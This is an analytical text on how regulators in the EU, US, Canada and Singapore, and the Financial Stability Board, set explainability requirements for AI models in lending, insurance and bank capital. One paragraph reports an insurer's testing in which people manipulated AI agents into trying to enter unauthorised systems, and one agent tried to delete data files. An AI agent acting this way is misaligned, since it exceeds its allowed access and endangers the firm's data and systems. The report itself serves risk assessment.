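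Human oversight is meant to catch such errors, but Prenio and Yong described weaknesses in it in 2021. Staff may accept a model's result to avoid having to justify a disagreement. The French supervisor ACPR also warned that someone who overrules a correct result could be held liable for the mistake. Both pressures are probably stronger when staff can't see the reasons for the model's result. Circuit breakers are limited because someone must decide in advance what counts as an extreme situation. The lender also needs a replacement when the model stops, and the simpler challenger from the first step would be an obvious choice.

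None of these safeguards gives a refused applicant the reasons for her refusal. A supervisor that relaxes its own standard for model risk can't waive her legal right to those reasons, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not discuss how a waiver would fit with that right. A lender with a waiver would presumably still need to explain individual decisions well enough for its refusal notices. In underwriting, a waiver could therefore relax only the supervisor's requirements for explaining the model as a whole.

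Without an agreed standard for checking explanations, it is also unclear how a supervisor would decide that a model's explainability gap is "limited". A supervisor could measure the share of decisions on which a simple explanatory model agrees with the black box. Rudin objects that even with 90% agreement, one explanation in ten is wrong, which gives people reason to distrust all of them.

Kanziga and colleagues offer another measure. Their hybrid model starts with a logistic regression and then corrects its estimate with XGBoost. For each person, they calculate

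$$\rho = \frac{p}{p + c}$$

where $p$ is the probability from the logistic regression and $c$ is the size of the correction. They call a prediction fully interpretable if $\rho$ is at least 0.9 and "ML-driven" if it is below 0.7. Suppose the logistic regression gives an applicant a 20% risk of default and XGBoost changes this by 5 percentage points. Then $\rho = 20/25 = 0.8$, so the prediction is only partially interpretable. But if the same model predicted repayment instead of default, the starting probability would be 80%, and $\rho = 80/85 \approx 0.94$ would make it fully interpretable. The explanation hasn't improved at all. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio depends on which outcome the model predicts, and this would be a serious defect in a regulatory threshold.

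Their results show why a supervisor shouldn't look only at the average gap. On survey data from four East African countries, the model put rural people in the ML-driven group 18 percentage points more often than urban people, and people with no more than primary education 32 points more often than those with more schooling. The model was predicting who had a bank account, not who would default. Some of the difference may also come from the formula, because the ratio tends to be low whenever the starting probability is low. Even if a model's average gap is small, its explanations could still be weakest for the people who already have the most trouble getting credit.

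### Stricter and looser alternatives

The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, was stricter in 2021. Prenio and Yong report its view that insurers should strive to use explainable algorithms, particularly in high-impact uses, even if they perform less well. Where no viable alternative exists, as with images, videos or text, an insurer can use other measures such as more human oversight. This fits much of the evidence above, because explainable models often lose little accuracy on ordinary tables, while black boxes are hardest to replace for images and text. The two approaches differ when a black box is clearly more accurate but an explainable model is still good enough to use. EIOPA would have the insurer try to do without the extra accuracy, whereas Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let it apply for a waiver.

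The International Association of Insurance Supervisors set out several options in 2025. Insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The second option reverses the roles that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues have in mind, since the black box becomes the challenger. It could work well where a few patterns account for most of the extra accuracy. In the earlier loan example, low income and high debt together added 8 points of risk beyond their separate effects. A lender could use a black box to find this pattern, then add one visible term for it to its simple model. The method is less promising for transaction histories, where the gain may come from thousands of small patterns. The association doesn't rule out using black boxes in decisions. For highly complex systems that insurers can't explain well enough, it suggests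 guardrails and human oversight, similar to the safeguards attached to a waiver.

Crisanto and colleagues report that some in the industry want regulators to focus on risk controls instead of explainability, while others would judge only whether a model's outputs are fair, ethical and lawful. There is a good argument for judging outputs, since supervisors can measure refusal rates and defaults directly, whereas a plausible explanation may be wrong, as may a human loan officer's stated reasons. But evidence on defaults arrives late. A mortgage model trained in good years could look excellent until unemployment rises, and by then the bank would already have made the loans. An applicant also can't learn from figures for a whole group whether the lender used the wrong income for her. Rules on risk controls would act earlier, but they would in effect waive explainability for every firm, without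 requiring any of them to show that its black box performs better.

### Capital models and the output floor

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call low explainability "trickier" when a bank uses the model to calculate regulatory capital. Intesa Sanpaolo's use of machine learning already makes this a practical problem. Regulators could forbid complex models for this purpose, but the authors worry that banks would then have less reason to develop them for managing risk. As a compromise, they suggest that regulators could allow such models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor than the one in Basel III, the current global bank rules.

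The floor works through risk-weighted assets, which count each of a bank's loans and other assets in proportion to its risk. Suppose the standard method gives a total of 100 and the bank's own model gives 60. Basel III does not let the bank go below 72.5% of the standard result. If the minimum capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets, the requirement is

$$K = 0.08 \times \max(M, f \times S)$$

where $M$ is the model's result, $S$ is the standard result and $f$ is the floor. The table adds an invented floor of 85% for complex AI models.

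| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's model, no floor | 60 | 4.8 |
| Bank's model, 72.5% floor | 72.5 | 5.8 |
| Bank's model, 85% floor | 85 | 6.8 |
| Standard method | 100 | 8.0 |

The stricter floor limits the damage if the model underestimates risk, and the supervisor can apply it without understanding the model. But the protection is only partial, because if the bank's true risk called for 95, it would still hold 0.8 too little capital.

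The floor also weakens the incentive it is meant to preserve. If the bank replaced a traditional internal model that gives 60 with a more accurate AI model that also gives 60, its capital requirement would rise from 5.8 to 6.8. The AI model would still require less capital than the standard method, but the bank would do better to keep the old model for capital and use the new one elsewhere. That might suit a cautious supervisor, but it would do little to encourage the use of AI in capital models.

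Limiting the types of exposure could also keep complex models out of the portfolios where they help most. A supervisor would feel safest allowing them for large consumer portfolios, where years of defaults provide plenty of evidence for checking the predictions. But Baesens and colleagues found the largest gains from the newest models in small samples and in portfolios with few defaults, where there is much less evidence. Banks also have to show that their capital models give "plausible and intuitive" results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from the Dutch authorities that AI can produce unintuitive estimates that turn out to be better than those of traditional models. In a portfolio with few defaults, it could take many years to find out whether an unintuitive estimate was better.

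## Matching explainability requirements to the use case

In the 2021 and 2025 papers, Prenio and his co-authors suggest ways for regulators to vary explainability requirements according to how a model is used. A bank that can't explain how its software sorts internal mail has a much smaller problem than one that can't explain its mortgage refusals.

### Four groups of models

Prenio and Yong first ask whether customers deal with the model or are directly affected by it and, if so, how much is at stake for them. For internal models, they ask whether the supervisor has to approve them. Every model must meet the general rules on governance, risk management and data privacy. The table shows the requirements they would add for an example from each group.

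| Example | Group | Added requirements | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | Customer-facing, low impact | Fairness, ethics and data privacy | Ordinary work of conduct supervisors |
| Creditworthiness model | Customer-facing, high impact | Stricter standards on all five principles and data privacy, with accountability and transparency towards customers | Closer scrutiny by conduct supervisors, industry-wide reviews |
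| Administrative tool | Internal, no approval needed | None | Ordinary work of prudential supervisors |
| Capital model | Internal, approval needed | Stricter reliability, accountability and transparency, but not towards customers | Closer scrutiny by prudential supervisors, industry-wide reviews |

A bank whose chatbot tells people how to replace a lost card must treat them fairly and protect their data, but it doesn't have to explain each answer. When a bank uses a model to assess creditworthiness, it has to tell applicants which data it used and how the data affected the decision, and give them a way to challenge the decision.

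The administrative tool needs no explanation if staff can check its output. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, describes a firm that uses a language model to summarise documents. Employees compare the summaries with the originals, and someone reviews each summary before it circulates within the firm.

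The capital model needs to be more transparent than the administrative tool, but only to the bank's own staff and its supervisor. The supervisor needs a global explanation, but borrowers don't need local ones because the model's capital figure doesn't decide whether any particular customer gets a loan.

The two uses overlap because the Basel rules require banks that calculate capital from their own credit ratings to also use those ratings when approving loans. A single model can therefore belong in two groups, so the groups are more useful for classifying uses than for classifying models. A bank with such a model would owe refused applicants an explanation even though it built the model partly for its supervisor.

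The hierarchy's bigger weakness is that it sorts internal models by whether the supervisor must approve them, although Prenio and Yong want requirements to reflect the risk to customers and to the firm. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to forecast how quickly depositors would withdraw their money in a crisis. A bad forecast could make the bank fail, but if the model doesn't need approval, it falls into the same group as the mail sorter.

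### From groups to a sliding scale

In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues replaced the groups with a scale. Their stylised graph shows how much explainability a supervisor might require, depending on how critical the use is and how complex the model is. The graph shows only relative levels, so a lender can't use it to tell whether its SHAP values are good enough.

Under the more practical test in their text, higher standards typically apply when a decision is likely to need explaining to outsiders, such as customers or regulators, or when a wrong output could be costly. This corrects the problem with the deposit model, which would face a high standard because of the damage an error could do. The capital model meets both conditions, since the supervisor is also an outsider.

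Either ground alone is enough. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the refused phone contract cost only about €10 a month, but the customer was still entitled to an explanation. A test based only on the sums at stake would have put that decision near the bottom of the scale.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that firms set acceptable explainability standards for their relevant uses and document how their high-impact models meet them, building on the risk ratings firms already give their models. This is practical because a bank knows its own systems better than its supervisor does. But the bank saves money by giving a model a low rating, so the supervisor would need to check the ratings or set a minimum for uses such as credit decisions.

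The standard for the most critical uses must also be achievable. According to Prenio and Yong, the French supervisor ACPR proposed that the strictest level of explanation should prove that an algorithm works correctly. This would require a line-by-line review of the code, an analysis of all the data and an examination of the model and its parameters. Some firms considered this unachievable. Requiring such proof for a particular use would effectively ban complex models from that use.

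### When the rating penalises opacity

Many risk ratings are higher for more complex models, and the UK's PRA lists poor explainability as one cause of complexity. As a result, the strictest explainability requirements fall on the models that are hardest to explain, an irony that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out.

A crude rating can extend explainability requirements to uses where they make little sense. For example, a bank might score each use from 1 to 3 on each of possible harm, complexity and opacity, add the scores, and require a detailed explanation for any use with a total of 7 or more.

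| Use | Harm | Complexity | Opacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decisions with a small decision tree | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Credit decisions with a neural network | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Sorting internal mail with a language model | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The bank would have to explain the mail sorter in detail but not the decision tree used for loans. The tree's low score does little harm, because anyone can read the tree. But explaining the mail sorter would waste money, since staff can forward a misdirected letter.

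The bank could avoid this by using the scores for different purposes. Possible harm and any duty to give reasons would determine how good the explanation has to be. Complexity and opacity would determine how much testing the bank must do to show that the explanation meets that standard. The same standard would then apply to both credit models. The bank could meet it for the tree by printing out the branches, while the network would need explanation techniques and a lot of testing. The mail sorter would need hardly any explanation.

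This also removes most of the irony, because meeting the same standard takes more work for the network, but the standard itself is no higher. The 2025 graph doesn't make clear which is intended. If the required level rises with complexity, supervisors could take that to mean either a better explanation or more evidence for an equally good one.

The Financial Stability Board's draft partly separates the scores. It defines a use's materiality as its importance to the firm's survival, critical operations and legal obligations, including those towards customers. The use's risk depends on features that could cause harm, such as autonomy, access to sensitive data and poor explainability. But the draft also makes the importance of explainability depend partly on risk, which creates the same circularity.

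Firms would assess a model's risk before and after applying controls. Good testing and oversight could therefore lower an opaque model's final risk rating without making the model easier to explain. That might justify a lower standard of explanation for a deposit forecast, but not for a loan refusal, because the applicant is still owed reasons.

There is still a good reason to rate risk separately from importance. The draft gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that has a minor job but can access sensitive data or the firm's computer systems. The Board published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026), that version includes the case of a life insurer that found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to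 delete data files. A rating based only on the importance of the agent's task could miss this danger, but the remedy is to restrict the agent's access, which would help more than explaining its behaviour.

### When a chatbot starts handling loans

A use can also become more critical after the firm has rated it. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often try AI in less important operations first and extend it to critical ones as they become comfortable with it.

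Suppose a bank's chatbot starts by answering questions about opening hours. The bank then lets it collect payslips for loan applications. Customers start asking it whether they have a chance of getting a loan, and it tells them. Finally, the bank has it recommend which applications to approve. By then it clearly belongs with the creditworthiness models, but the bank should probably have moved it there earlier, because a customer who is told she has no chance may never apply. She then gets no refusal notice and no reasons, although the chatbot has affected her almost as much as a formal refusal would have.

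This kind of drift is much more likely with language models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an observation by Singapore's MAS that banks typically use conventional AI for the specific purpose they trained it for, while generative AI suits a wider range of uses. For example, a chatbot may start giving mortgage advice if a customer asks for it, which a default model built with XGBoost can't do.

Under the Financial Stability Board's draft, firms would reassess each use at regular intervals and after certain events, such as a decision to extend it to critical operations. This should catch the bank connecting the chatbot to its loan system, because someone has to approve and build the connection. It could miss customers' questions about their chances, since nobody at the bank decided to offer that service. The bank could block the chatbot from discussing eligibility and regularly check a sample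 of conversations to see whether the block works.

Once the chatbot handles applications, explaining only its final recommendation may not be enough. For systems that carry out several steps, the draft suggests tracing the intermediate decisions and the tools the system used. Such a log could show that the chatbot never opened an applicant's latest payslip. But if the chatbot opened every document and still recommended refusal, the log might not show which fact led it to do so.

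### American guidance and European law

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also supersedes a 2021 statement on models used to combat money laundering. The OCC, one of the three regulators, describes the new approach as risk-based in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

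The guidance should be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, according to its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

Excluding a technology from the guidance fits poorly with sorting models by use. A neural network that scores loan applicants falls under the guidance, but a language model that reads the same applications and recommends decisions does not, even though the stakes are the same and the language model is harder to explain. The lender has a legal duty to give reasons in both cases, but that duty does little to show whether the model is sound.

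The OCC's 2021 handbook had come close to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose on explainability. If a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook called for a judgement on whether the model was explainable enough for its use. A US bank can depart from supervisory guidance without a formal waiver, because guidance lacks the force of law. Examiners can still object if they think the bank is managing its risks badly.

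The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk mainly through a list of uses. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Prenio and Yong cited the 2021 proposal for the Act as an example of tailoring rules to uses. Under the 2026 amendments, the obligations for these uses start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

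Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the firms using them to interpret the output and use it properly. This is in addition to the customer's right to an explanation. The Act has no exemption for models that predict unusually well. A listed system isn't considered high-risk if it only does narrow or preparatory work that doesn't materially influence decisions, unless it profiles people. This exception might cover software that organizes loan documents, but it is very unlikely to cover credit scoring.

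The table shows where the four examples fall, assuming that the chatbot and the administrative tool run on language models and the other two are neural networks.

| Example | US guidance of 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | Outside | Not high-risk, but customers must know they are dealing with AI |
| Creditworthiness model | Covered | High-risk |
| Administrative tool | Outside | Not high-risk |
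| Capital model | Covered | Not high-risk |

The Act and the 2021 hierarchy differ most clearly on the capital model. Prenio and Yong put it under strict prudential scrutiny, while the Act's preamble excludes models that calculate regulatory capital from the high-risk category. The Act is mainly meant to protect people's safety and rights, and the EU has separate rules for bank capital. But if a bank also uses the model's ratings to decide on consumer loans, that use is high-risk.

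The Act's preamble also excludes fraud detection. A customer whose card the bank wrongly blocks may badly want an explanation, so the 2025 test could point to a higher standard than the Act requires. The bank would have to weigh the customer's interest against the risk that explaining the block would help fraudsters.

A fixed list gives a firm less room to choose a convenient rating, and it handles deliberate changes of use fairly well. If a bank turns a general chatbot into a tool for assessing creditworthiness, the bank can take on the legal obligations of the system's provider. But the people who write the list can't anticipate every harmful use, and the model that forecasts deposit withdrawals isn't on it.

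### Rules that leave the rating to firms

Canada and Singapore have firms rate their own models or uses. Canada's banking and insurance regulator, OSFI, issued its final guideline E-23 in September 2025. The FSI's explainability paper came out the same month and covers only the 2023 draft. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. Firms have to consider factors such as portfolio size, the model's complexity and autonomy, and its effect on customers. They also have to manage riskier models more intensively. Because autonomy counts, the chatbot's rating should rise once it starts acting on loan applications by itself.

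The Canadian draft also expected validators to make sure that relevant stakeholders could understand the model. Such a guideline leaves room for judgement about how much understanding is enough, so a bank with an opaque but accurate model would presumably have to justify it to OSFI.

MAS proposed a similar approach in November 2025 and issued its final guidelines in October 2026. Under the proposal, firms would rate AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, then match their controls, including those for explainability, to the rating. Reliance is a useful addition because a credit model can do less damage when it gives a loan officer a second opinion than when it makes the decision alone, at least if the officer thinks independently. But both countries include complexity in the rating, so a firm that simply added up the factors could end up with the mail-sorter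 problem.

MAS guidelines are not legally binding, although MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when assessing its risks. A Singaporean bank that falls short of them therefore doesn't strictly need a waiver, but it has good reason to explain why it fell short.

The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices are voluntary. The draft suggests that limited explainability may be acceptable for some fraud detection, because less explainable models can predict much better. Credit and insurance decisions may require more explainability. A firm that can't explain a model well can compensate by restricting its uses, testing it more, comparing it with challenger models or increasing human oversight. According to DIGIT, the final version still recommends favouring explainable models where appropriate and adding controls where transparency is limited.

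Of all these texts, the draft comes closest to the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, and in some ways it is more permissive. They would have a regulator decide on the exception, whereas the draft lets the firm decide whether its controls bring the risk within its own limits, even in high-risk uses. If the controls don't, the firm should consider a more explainable alternative, "even if performance is inferior". A firm that tolerates more risk could therefore accept an opaque credit model that a competitor would reject, although applicants would bear some of the harm from its mistakes.

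The draft cites the 2025 FSI paper on the narrower point that explanation techniques have limitations and can involve trade-offs. The citation doesn't show that the Board took its approach to tiering or compensating controls from Prenio and his co-authors. On compensating controls, the draft instead cites the International Association of Insurance Supervisors and the European Central Bank's banking supervisors.
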